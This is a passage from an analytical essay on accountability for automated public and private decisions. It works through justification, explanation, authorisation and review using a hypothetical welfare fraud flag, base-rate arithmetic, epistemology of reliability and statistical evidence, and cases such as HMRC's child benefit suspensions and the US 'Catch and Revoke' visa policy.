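# Justified, explained, authorised, reviewed: four conditions for accountability of automated decisions

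## What accountability for an automated decision requires

An automated decision is a decision about a person made by a computer system, or by another person relying on the system's output. Public bodies make such decisions about welfare, housing and immigration, and private firms make them about credit and jobs. The question of accountability is whether anyone has to answer for these decisions, to whom, and for what. Epistemologists, computer scientists, administrative lawyers and auditors have each worked on parts of that question, often using the same words to mean different things.

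Suppose a welfare agency's computer system flags a woman as a likely fraudster, and she learns by letter that this month's payment will not arrive. The claimant, who knows of nothing she has done wrong, asks whether the decision was right. Her adviser at a local charity asks which facts about her raised the flag and what happened between the flag and the letter. A lawyer asks who had the power to stop the payment, and her member of parliament asks who has checked the decision since. They are asking, respectively, whether the decision was justified, explained, authorised and reviewed, and an answer to one question may not answer the others.

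The woman is invented, but Britain had a close parallel in 2025. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, and it used travel records to look for parents who had left the country and were still claiming. The records were unreliable. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes unused airline bookings that made families look like emigrants. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) counts 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025, after which HMRC paused to deal with the problems. According to the report's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, HMRC had suspended these claims at the outset and by April 2026 had confirmed 59% of them as eligible.

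### From a score to a stopped payment

Many decision systems compute a score for each case from data about it, and the organisation acts when the score passes a threshold. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, use a bank as their example. A model trained on the records of past borrowers uses an applicant's income, employment, debts and credit history to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank refuses the loan if that probability exceeds the threshold. A welfare agency can score claimants for fraud in the same way. Suppose that a claimant scores 0.8 and that the agency stops payments above 0.6. Her score is an estimate about her that rests largely on other people's histories. Someone at the agency chose the threshold, and a lower one would catch more fraud but also stop more honest people's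 payments.

If the payment stops as soon as the score crosses the threshold, without anyone at the agency looking at the claim, the decision is fully automated. If an official sees the flag and decides whether to stop the payment, it is partly automated. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count both as automated decision-making, whereas the European Union's data protection law keeps its stricter rules for solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The wider definition suits the way organisations use these systems. As Tajouri and colleagues point out, most so-called decision tools only produce a recommendation, which a person may follow or ignore. They reserve the word "decision" for the step that changes the situation.

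That step is not always easy to find. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that helps to select Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department maintains that its staff will always decide the selected cases. On that description, the model affects who has to go through a review but doesn't decide anyone's benefit. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, found that only 21% of the department's reviews identify a payment error, and it worries about the stress for people whose claims turn out to be correct. For these people, the review is the only effect of being selected. It therefore seems better to treat selection for review as a separate decision from the one an official later makes about the money.

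### The actor and the forum

In politics, "accountability" is often little more than a word of praise. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an entire agency, and the forum can be a superior, a minister, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. Cobbe and colleagues adopt this definition for algorithmic systems, and Brandes (2026) also starts from it in *Record Sufficiency*, a proposal for what a record of a decision should contain.

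Bovens's definition distinguishes accountability from transparency, participation and control. An agency that publishes its system's code is transparent, but that alone does not make it accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the code. Consulting claimants' groups before the launch is participation, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. A minister's order to the agency is control, and it becomes part of an accountability relation only if the agency must afterwards explain and justify what it did. Scholars disagree about the definition's last element, the possibility of consequences. Some would settle for reporting, justification and debate, but Bovens sides with those who also require possible consequences, since without them the actor is only handing over information. A telephone line on which the claimant can ask about her payment, but cannot say anything that would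 have an effect, would fail his test.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The claimant needs the mechanism, because conscientious staff are of limited use to her if none of them has to answer to anyone.

The four properties bear on different parts of the accountability relation. Explanation belongs to the opening stage, in which the actor informs the forum. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how a system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights. Anyone questioning the calculation would have needed that information first. Justification matters both when the actor gives the forum its reasons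 and when the forum judges whether good reasons supported the decision. Authorisation supplies a standard for that judgement, since a court will ask whether the agency had the power it used. It also helps to establish who must answer. Bovens calls the difficulty of finding the person responsible in a large organisation the problem of many hands, and an automated decision to stop a payment involves many people, from those who commissioned the system to the official who acted on the flag. Review matters most at the end, when a forum with the power to restore the payment can act on its judgement.

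Accountability can exist without review, though. Bovens counts ombudsmen and audit offices as accountability forums even if they cannot enforce a remedy. He observes that they usually can only expose a failure, and parliament has to put pressure on the minister. In the Child Benefit case, for example, after the National Audit Office had reported, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), sent a parliamentary committee updated figures and offered to discuss progress at the committee's evidence session on 9 September 2026. HMRC was answering for its campaign, but no family obtained a review of its own suspended payment this way, because neither the auditors nor the committee had the power to restore payments.

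Different forums also apply different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, and the courts' criteria are the most exact. Courts judge public bodies by administrative law, which covers, for instance, whether an authority had the power to take a decision and whether it followed a fair procedure. In England, the senior courts have developed this law over decades through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful and generally not whether it was the best one. Banks and online platforms mostly fall outside administrative law and are accountable under other rules, such as those on data protection or discrimination. Cobbe and colleagues do not want to impose public-sector standards on private firms, but they would apply the same breadth of inquiry, from before the decision through to its effects.

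### State, possibility and activity

Each of the four properties has a state, a possibility and an activity, and English has closely related words for them.

| State | Possibility | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| *Justified*: good reasons support the decision, whether or not anyone has stated them | *Justifiable*: someone is able to state good reasons for it and defend them | *Justifying*: someone offers the decision subject or another forum reasons for it |
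| *Explained*: a true account of how or why the decision came about accompanies it, and its audience can understand that account | *Explainable*: someone is able to produce such an account | *Explaining*: someone gives the account to a particular audience |
| *Authorised*: someone with the legal power took the decision, or it came about through a procedure with that power | *Authorisable*: the law allows someone to take the decision or to confer the power to take it | *Authorising*: someone confers the power, or approves the decision in exercise of it |
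| *Reviewed*: someone other than the original decider, with power to change the decision or send it back, has examined it | *Reviewable*: a route to such an examination and the necessary records both exist | *Reviewing*: that person carries out the examination |

Of the four conditions, justification has the longest philosophical history. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, Alston distinguishes the state of being justified in a belief from the activity of justifying it. Someone who sees milk on the table may be justified in believing it is there without having done anything to show that it is. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman leaves open whether someone with a justified belief can state a justification for it, so he also separates being justified from being able to justify. Both were writing about beliefs, but the distinction also applies to decisions. For example, an agency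 with overwhelming evidence can be justified in stopping a payment before anyone has given the claimant a reason.

Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, rejects the separation, arguing that being justified is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend one's belief when someone asks under appropriate conditions. A man who insists on a surprising claim, offers reasons that plainly fail to support it and cannot answer the objection should, it seems, give up the claim or find better reasons. Alston could say that the man has only misreported the facts that determine whether he is justified, and that those facts do not depend on the conversation. Leite thinks this misdescribes what people do when they give reasons. Someone who has to say why she believes something usually considers what supports it rather than investigating how she came to believe it, and by offering a reason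 she commits herself to holding the belief on that ground. If so, the reasons on which a belief rests are partly produced by the activity of justifying it.

Leite's view is somewhat plausible in the claimant's case. An official who stopped her payment and can defend this only by saying that the system raised a flag does not seem justified, even if she later proves to be a fraudster. But the table applies "justified" to the decision, not to the official, and there may have been good reasons for the stop that nobody at the agency could have stated.

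Much apparent disagreement about automated decisions arises because people use terms from different columns. An agency can be right that its system is explainable while a claimant is right that nobody has explained anything to her. A minister may call the stop reviewable because claimants can appeal, even if nobody has reviewed it. Research on AI also uses "justification" in different senses. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) derives the noun from the state of being justified, so that justification is, roughly, what makes a response one that gets things right. Tajouri and colleagues use it for the activity of offering reasons meant to establish a decision's legitimacy, which succeeds when the recipient can endorse those reasons after reasoned deliberation. That is a sensible account of justifying something to someone, but as an account of being justified, it would make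 the rightness of a stopped payment depend on how the recipient responds to the letter.

The relation between the columns also varies from row to row, which makes it easier to slide from one column to another. A reviewed decision requires an act of reviewing, and an explained decision requires an act of explaining, so in those rows it is safe to infer the act from the state. With justification the inference fails in both directions, since good reasons can support a decision that no one has defended, and an official can defend a decision that no good reason supports. Authorisation does depend on an earlier act, but that act may be a statute passed long before the claimant applied.

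### Output, decision, rule and system

Disputes also arise because people apply the same word to different things. The claimant's score of 0.8 is a single output. An analyst can explain it and ask whether the evidence supports it, but it makes little sense to ask who had the legal power to produce it, because the score alone takes nothing away from her. Stopping her payment is a single decision. That decision applies a rule, which is to stop every payment with a score above 0.6, and the rule is part of a system made up of the software and its data, the staff, the letters and the arrangements for appeal.

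A finding about one of these does not transfer to the next. The National Audit Office reports HMRC's estimate that its travel-data campaign returned £14 for every £1 spent, where the Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect at least £3. HMRC put the gross savings at £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had first assumed for 2025-26. If sound, these figures count in favour of the campaign, but they do not justify suspending the payment of a family that never boarded its flight. Conversely, a lender could fully explain one customer's credit limit without revealing that its algorithm gives men higher limits than women. Cobbe and colleagues cite the regulators who investigated Apple Card after complaints of such a pattern.

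Researchers in explainable AI make a related distinction between local explanations, which account for one output, and global ones, which account for a model's behaviour over all its inputs. Even a global explanation covers only the model, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often start outside it, in what an organisation uses the model for or in a false assumption about the data. The unused airline bookings were a problem of this kind. An accurate account of how a family's record led to an enquiry could have left out the important fact that a booking did not prove the family had travelled.

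For the same reason, Cobbe and colleagues want records that let reviewers examine both individual decisions and the whole process. If a tribunal restores the claimant's payment but the agency leaves its threshold at 0.6, the next person with the same score will lose their payment too.

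## When an automated decision is justified

When the agency stopped the claimant's payment, it treated the flag as a sign of fraud, and that sign as a sufficient reason to withhold her money. Each step needs its own justification. Whether to believe an output depends on the evidence for it, but whether to act on it also depends on how the action will affect someone if the output is wrong. An agency can have good grounds to believe that a claimant probably committed fraud without having good grounds to stop her payment. It can also have good grounds to phone her about a fraud it thinks unlikely.

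### What a flag is evidence of

Suppose that 2% of claimants commit fraud, and the system flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 claimants, it would flag 180 of the 200 who commit fraud and 490 of the 9,800 who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest claimants | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

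The system classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claimants correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%. Yet only 180 of the 670 people it flags are fraudsters, or about 27%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result: (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

Most of the accuracy comes from honest claimants whom the system doesn't flag. There are so many of them that a system which never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. An official handling a flagged claim needs to know how likely a flagged claimant is to have committed fraud. That probability is 27%, compared with 2% for claimants overall. The official would therefore be justified in believing that this claimant is far more likely than average to have committed fraud, but not in believing that she has committed it, since most flagged claimants have not.

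The claimant's score was 0.8, and the agency's threshold was 0.6. These numbers are not accurate probabilities of fraud. If they were, more than 60% of the flagged claimants would be fraudsters, but only 27% are. At best, the score can rank claimants by how likely they are to be fraudsters. The 27% is an average over everyone above the threshold, and the share may well be higher among people who score about 0.8. To find out, the agency would have to investigate a good number of such cases and count the fraudsters.

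### Having reasons and relying on them

Epistemologists distinguish two kinds of justification. Someone has *propositional* justification for a belief if she has good reasons for it, even if she holds it for some other reason or does not hold it at all. Her belief is *doxastically* justified only if she holds it because of those reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two things that together entail a third, but believes the third through wishful thinking. His belief in the third is not justified, although he had good grounds for it.

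Suppose a benefits official has read payslips from a job that a claimant never declared, but it is her accent on the telephone that convinces him she is a fraudster. The payslips give him propositional justification, but his belief is not doxastically justified because he doesn't base it on them. His conclusion is right, but his reason for it matters because it could lead him to the same conclusion about the next claimant with that accent, whose file contains no payslips.

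Alston draws a separate distinction between being justified and showing that one is justified. The official could have relied on the payslips without ever mentioning them. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, Alston also asks what someone must do to meet an obligation, using the example of a host who ought to make a guest feel welcome. On an objective view, the host meets the obligation only if the guest feels welcome. On what Alston calls a cognitive view, the host need only do what he has good reason to think will work. For belief, the objective view requires adequate evidence, while the cognitive view requires only that the believer be justified in thinking the evidence adequate.

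An official may meet the cognitive standard if his managers have told him that the flag is 95% accurate and he has never heard of base rates. He has done the best he could with what he knew, which is what Alston thinks being blameless usually means. But the claimant asked whether the decision was right, not whether the official was to blame, so the objective standard seems the relevant one. The official's evidence was inadequate by that standard, and whoever gave him the wrong percentage is probably at fault.

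### Reliability and the clairvoyant

The official who reads payslips can say what his evidence is, but one who sees only a flag from a machine learning model often cannot, and possibly nobody else at the agency can either. Reliabilism, Goldman's 1979 theory, allows for justified belief in such cases. In its simplest version, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman left the required proportion vague, but it must be well above half. The believer need not know that the process is reliable or how it works, just as most people can form justified beliefs by sight without being able to explain how their eyesight works.

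By this test, it is unreliable to conclude that a claimant is a fraudster because the fraud system flagged them, since that conclusion is wrong 73% of the time. Concluding that an unflagged claimant is honest is reliable, as it is right in 9,310 of 9,330 cases. It is therefore not very informative to call the system as a whole reliable or unreliable.

Goldman added that a belief inferred from other beliefs is justified only if those beliefs are justified and the inference is of a kind that usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. HMRC's campaign seems to have relied on unjustified premises. It may be reasonable to infer that a family has emigrated if it flew out and did not return within a certain time. But when the record of the outward flight was only an unused booking, HMRC started from a false premise and wrongly concluded that the family had emigrated.

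The best-known objection to reliabilism comes from Laurence BonJour, who imagines a man named Norman with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day, he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and a reliable process produced it, yet Norman seems unjustified in holding it. Internalists such as BonJour conclude that justification depends on the reasons available from the believer's own point of view. An official who believes every flag without any information about the system's record is in much the same position as Norman, even if the system is highly reliable.

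Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people carry mental lists of processes they regard as reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles things on most people's list of unreliable processes, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even though the story stipulates that his clairvoyance is reliable. This may well explain the reaction, but it is a theory of how people attribute justification, and two people with different experiences of government computers could judge the same official differently. Jack Lyons instead restricts reliabilism, arguing that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system, such as vision, that developed through learning and innate constraints. Norman's power presumably did not develop this way. But the restriction does not apply to the official's belief, because he infers fraud from what he sees on a screen.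 Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, more directly rejects BonJour's premises, which he thinks rely on a highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility.

Even if the reliabilists are right about Norman, an agency should still measure how often its flags are correct, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its officials' beliefs come from a reliable process. It also has to use a method that could reveal incorrect flags. In Jonathan Vogel's example, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such observations she concludes that the gauge is accurate. She has never checked the tank any other way, so she could not have discovered a fault. An agency would repeat her mistake if it recorded every stopped payment as a detected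 fraud and then cited the total as proof that the flag works.

### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers of science faced the problem of opaque computation earlier, in computer simulations, which go through far more steps than a person can follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adopt Paul Humphreys's idea that a process is opaque to someone who does not know all the elements that matter to its result. They say this can happen either because the person has no access to the steps or because they have access but cannot check them all. If justified belief required checking every step, hardly anyone would be justified in believing the result of a large simulation. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a researcher can be justified without this check if the result comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time.

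So far this is Goldman's theory applied to computers, but Durán and Formanek add something that Goldman left out. A researcher who thinks a simulation reliable must have reasons for thinking so, and the methods that supply those reasons must be reliable too. They discuss four sources of such reasons, all of which have a counterpart in the welfare agency:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the intended model, and validation compares its results with the world. The agency would test its code and then find out how many flagged claimants had committed fraud.
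- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several quite different models and see whether they agree. If the agency's models all used the same faulty travel records, their agreement would show little.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* The agency could look at how similar methods have performed elsewhere.
- *Expert knowledge.* Fraud investigators can judge whether the model uses sensible indicators. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source when it stands alone.

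The added requirement partly meets BonJour's objection, since an official can point to tests that Norman never had. It also creates a regress, because the validation is only as good as the investigators' findings on who committed fraud, and those findings need support too. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends. In practice an agency has to stop somewhere, and it would do better to stop at a tribunal's findings after hearing both sides than at its own records of stopped payments.

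*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. It groups the indicators of reliability under technical performance, the use of scientific and expert knowledge, and acceptance by relevant communities after debate, testing and replication. Its main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and the network scored 0.954. This score is the probability that the network ranks a random photograph from the "criminal" group above a random one from the other group, though Durán reads it as correct classification about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had picked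 up some real pattern in the photographs.

Durán denies that the network justifies believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any established knowledge about either. His conclusion is surely right, but a reliabilist may not be able to reach it. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, and if the network did so, his definition would seem to make belief in its outputs justified. He could answer that the network would not stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs, a doubt he does express. In that case, the missing science matters only as a sign that the network will fail on other photographs. Or he could say that the belief would be unjustified even if the network were accurate everywhere, but then justification needs something besides reliability,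 and the internalists were at least partly right.

It is also unclear which process has to be reliable, a difficulty epistemologists call the generality problem. When Smith sees a maple tree outside his window, the process that produces his belief that it is there could be vision, vision on a sunny afternoon, or perception in general, and each may have a different success rate. Similarly, the fraud flag might be right for 27% of flagged claimants overall, but for 50% of the self-employed and 10% of those with relatives abroad, and a claimant can belong to both groups. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises this problem for cases in which a doctor and a machine learning system disagree about a diagnosis. The doctor may be more reliable at one level of generality and the system at another, so a rule of deferring to the more reliable of the two may not settle which to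 follow.

Reliability also varies with place and time. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' judgements. A fraud model that performed well before a change in benefit rules may do worse afterwards. This variation is a good reason to ask for recent figures on people like the claimant, even though nobody has a general rule for deciding who counts as like her.

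Some philosophers think that an official should know that the claimant has committed fraud, rather than just have a justified belief that she has. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) considers what this would require of a machine learning system and discusses a condition called safety, under which a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose a system correctly flags a claimant, but would also have flagged her if she had been honest and someone had mistyped her date of birth. The official's belief is then true partly by luck. This kind of luck is less likely with a robust system, whose outputs do not change with trivial differences in the data.

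### From belief to action

Whether to stop a payment depends on the good and harm that stopping it could do, as well as on the probability of fraud. Suppose that wrongly stopping a payment does three times as much harm as rightly stopping one does good. If the probability of fraud is *p*, the expected good of stopping is *p* and the expected harm is 3 × (1 − *p*). Stopping is worthwhile only if *p* > 3 × (1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above 75%. Only 27% of the agency's flagged payments are fraudulent, so stopping all 670 would do 180 units of good and 1,470 units of harm. To reach 75% while still catching 180 fraudsters, the agency would have to reduce its wrong flags from 490 to 60.

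The required probability varies with the action. Suppose a short telephone call harms an honest claimant only a tenth as much as catching a fraudster does good. The same calculation then gives a threshold of about 9%, so the flag justifies the call. Under computational reliabilism, as described in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a reliable process gives people defeasible reasons to use its outputs in action and further deliberation, meaning reasons that other information can override. If the claimant answers the call and produces her payslips, the agency can no longer rely on the flag.

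In Britain, reviews by the Department for Work and Pensions find a payment error in 21% of cases. That rate may be high enough to justify a review if reviews are quick and considerate, but may be too low if they cause months of anxiety. HMRC went further and suspended claims. Since 59% of the suspended claims proved eligible, at most 41% of the suspensions can have been correct. Whether they were justified depends on how much harm a suspension did to a family, but with the ratio of three to one they were not.

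The number three reflects a judgement about how bad it is for an honest person to go without money, compared with how bad it is for a fraudster to keep it. Testing cannot supply that judgement. The agency makes one whenever it sets a threshold, whether or not anyone there thinks of it that way.

### Statistical evidence against one person

Suppose the agency improves its flag until 80% of flagged claimants are fraudsters. Stopping a hundred flagged claimants' payments now does 80 units of good and 60 of harm, so the calculation favours stopping them. Many people would still hesitate to take away a woman's payment just because four in five people with her characteristics are fraudsters.

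The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case that produces the same hesitation. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of a ticket, and neither side has any other evidence about him. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, and the probability that he did not pay is 50.1%. It still seems wrong to find against him. If it were right, the organisers could win the same case against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

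*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses two cases which show that the problem with 50.1% is not simply that it is too low. In the first, a bus causes harm, and an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. Courts accept such testimony and base findings on it. In the second, there is no witness, but the company runs about 70% of the buses in the area. The probability is the same, yet courts are reluctant to hold the company liable.

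Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that a court needs individualised evidence, which has a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. The colour of the bus caused the witness's testimony, whereas the company's market share has no such connection to this accident. Enoch and his colleagues appeal to sensitivity instead. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same. Martin Smith proposes that the evidence should be such that, if the finding were false, its falsity would need an explanation. When a witness is wrong, there has to be a reason, such as poor light or a lie. If the spectator did pay, there is nothing to explain, since everyone already knew that 499 people had paid.

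Sceptics reply that the distinction is an illusion. A witness's 70% is also a statistic, drawn from how often people like her are right, and a court that refuses equally good evidence of another kind will make more mistakes. Enoch and his colleagues take this objection seriously. They think sensitivity explains why statistical evidence seems inferior, but in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* they deny that this explanation can vindicate the law's practice, and they warn against making a fetish of knowledge. Enoch and Spectre (2019) repeat this scepticism in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, a reply to Michael Pardo, who argues that safety, not sensitivity, is what matters in law. If a rule of evidence led courts to convict more innocent people, having more knowledge in the remaining cases would do little to make up for that harm.

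*Sense and “Sensitivity”*, by Enoch and Fisher, combines the epistemic defence of the rule with a practical one based on incentives. A spectator deciding whether to climb the fence knows his choice will hardly affect the statistics about the crowd. If courts relied on those statistics, he would be just as likely to lose in court after paying as after climbing, and the law would give him no reason to pay.

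These accounts differ in theory, but under each of them the agency should look at what produced the fraud flag. If the system flagged the claimant because wages from an undeclared job appeared in her bank account, the evidence is causally connected to the fraud, and an honest claimant would not have produced it. If it flagged her because of her age, district and family size, it would have flagged her whether or not she was honest. If she is honest, the system need not have malfunctioned, because it wrongly flags some people even when it works as expected. Many models use both kinds of information, so the agency may have to examine which inputs made the difference in her case.

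Statistics are a much better basis for deciding whom to investigate. An inspector who checks tickets in the part of the rodeo where most people have climbed in accuses nobody, and the check produces evidence about each person. The Department for Work and Pensions says it uses its model in this way. In a loan decision, the bank is predicting whether an applicant will repay, so it would make little sense to demand evidence caused by a default that has not happened. Applicants may have other complaints about the use of group data, but the puzzle about statistical evidence is most serious for decisions that treat someone as having done something wrong.

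### Reasons for the decision and reasons of the decider

Having grounds for a belief differs from believing on those grounds, and a similar distinction applies to actions. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, and a motivating reason is the consideration on which the decider acted. Suppose the claimant did conceal a job, and an official stopped her payment to meet a monthly target. Her concealed wages are a normative reason for stopping the payment. The target is the official's motivating reason, and it does not count in favour of stopping her payment in particular. The decision can still be justified, as the table above defines the term, because good reasons support it. But the official has acted badly, and courts often care about this too.

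When the software stops her payment automatically, nobody has a motivating reason for stopping hers in particular. People had reasons for buying the system and choosing the threshold, but they made those choices before her case arose. The software has no aims, so the inputs that raised her score did not motivate it. Those inputs are not necessarily normative reasons either. Living in a certain district does not count in favour of stopping anyone's payment, even where it correlates with fraud. At most, it is evidence of something that does, such as undeclared income.

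A "good reason" for a decision can mean a fact that supports it or evidence the agency had or could reasonably have found, and the difference matters when someone judges the agency afterwards. If an agency stopped a payment on a 27% probability of fraud and the claimant later turned out to be a fraudster, the fraud was a reason for the stop, but nothing the agency knew or could reasonably have found out was a sufficient reason. It seems best to say that the decision was correct but not justified. Otherwise an agency could stop payments at random and claim to have been justified whenever it was lucky. Conversely, a careful agency with overwhelming evidence will sometimes stop an honest person's payment. That decision can have been justified at the time although it was incorrect, and the agency should reverse it when the truth comes out.

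A rule can be justified even when some of its applications are not. Suppose the agency suspends a payment if a flagged claimant does not answer two letters within a month. This may be a good rule, since it gives honest people a chance to reply and most fraudsters may not reply. Now suppose a claimant is in hospital and a nurse has rung the office to say so. Because the official knows this, the claimant's silence is no longer a reason to suspect fraud, and suspending her payment is not justified, although the rule still is.

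Rules save time and treat people alike, and officials who make exceptions whenever they see fit will sometimes be wrong or favour people they like. These are reasons to limit exceptions, for instance by listing them or requiring a second official's approval, but they don't show that suspending the payment of a woman known to be in hospital is justified. If the agency has automated the rule so completely that nobody can enter the nurse's message, the system has a defect that the rule itself does not have.

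### Justifying the system to the public

Several choices behind a decision, including the ratio of three to one, apply to the population as a whole, and no individual case can settle them. Pamuk, a political theorist, argues that these choices are where justification matters most. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, an article that shares its main title with Durán's chapter, distinguishes five things that a government could justify:

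- why the decision was appropriate in the individual case;
- why the decision rule or algorithm is justified;
- why the system aims at one particular measure of success;
- how the designers trained the algorithm for that aim, and how well;
- what the system does to relations between people and to the distribution of benefits and burdens in society.

Much of the work on explaining AI deals with the individual case and the rule. Pamuk thinks the rest of the list has more to do with how a system exercises power. She calls for system-level justifications, in which the officials who buy and run a system defend its purpose, design and effects in terms the public can understand.

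To work out what standards the public should use to judge automated decisions, Pamuk draws on Jeremy Waldron's distinction between two kinds of accountability. Forensic accountability assesses conduct against existing norms. In agent-centred accountability, an agent owes an account to a principal, who can decide on the criteria. Existing law may be enough for judging a system that only applies that law. But a machine learning system can create new groups of winners and losers, as a new budget does, so Pamuk concludes that citizens should judge it by standards they settle politically. Officials may appeal to controversial or partisan values, provided that they defend them in public and may face consequences.

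Her main example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in March 2025. The State Department would use an AI tool to search foreign students' online posts for signs of support for Hamas or other groups the government had designated as terrorist, and revoke the visas of students whose posts matched. News outlets counted 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government at first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It did not show the students the evidence against them or describe AI's role.

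In Pamuk's view, a list of the phrases the tool weighted most heavily would not have been enough. Students would have learned which words to avoid, giving the government more control over what they said. She would ask how the developers defined "terrorist" or "pro-Hamas", whose speech they used as training data, and whether the tool affected some nationalities more than others. She would also ask how the system weighs wrongly revoking a visa against missing a real sympathiser. This question has the same form as the one about the harm of wrongly stopping a payment, and it is hard to see how a technical expert could answer it for the public.

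Openness alone does not produce such answers. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data, invited outside evaluations and let a researcher observe the screening centre. Academics then disagreed about whether the tool increased or reduced racial disparities. Pamuk objects that county officials never defended their aims and trade-offs in a forum where the families most affected could respond.

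Pamuk's case is persuasive about the system, but a student who has lost her visa may have a different complaint. Suppose the State Department had answered all of Pamuk's questions well and Congress, after an open debate, had accepted the error rate. Suppose also that the stated ground for revoking the student's visa was that she supported a terrorist group, when she had quoted a Hamas slogan in order to condemn it. The public decision to tolerate some mistakes would not make the revocation correct, or give the department a reason to let it stand once she had pointed out the mistake. The student's claim is to an individual answer. Pamuk acknowledges that she differs here from Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that individuals have a right to explanation.

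The example raises a further difficulty for standards that citizens determine politically. Pamuk describes citizens as co-principals in whose name the government has set up the system, but foreign students are not citizens and cannot vote. Pamuk also mentions protest and activism as ways of holding officials to account, but a student who fears for her visa has good reason to avoid both. Citizens may take up her cause, but the people most exposed to this system still depend on others to set fair standards for it.

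Pamuk can reply that she means political accountability to supplement individual challenges in the courts, not replace them. She can also point out that individual answers miss patterns. Her example is the algorithm that Britain used to predict A-level grades after school-leaving exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Explaining to one of them how she could have earned a better grade would have hidden this pattern. Once officials explained which schools had lost out and why, there were protests and two senior officials left their posts, even though, according to Pamuk, the algorithm had broken no law.

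The difference between the two examples helps to show when an individual answer is indispensable. With the exams cancelled, nobody could find out what grade a student would have achieved, so much of the argument had to be about whether the method was fair. A visa revocation under "Catch and Revoke" rests on a claim about what a student has posted, and an official can check that claim by reading the posts. The benefit claimant's case is like the visa case, because the agency can ask about her earnings before it stops her payment.

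## What it is to explain an automated decision

The claimant's adviser asked which facts about her client raised the flag and what happened between the flag and the letter. Explaining the decision means saying how it came about, and an honest explanation might show that the decision was bad. The adviser's question also has many true answers, and some would help her client far more than others.

### Causes, contrasts and audiences

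On a common view in philosophy, explaining an event means giving information about its causes. Most events have many causes. The claimant's payment stopped because her score was above 0.6, but also because someone chose 0.6 as the threshold, because the agency bought a fraud system, and because she applied for the benefit.

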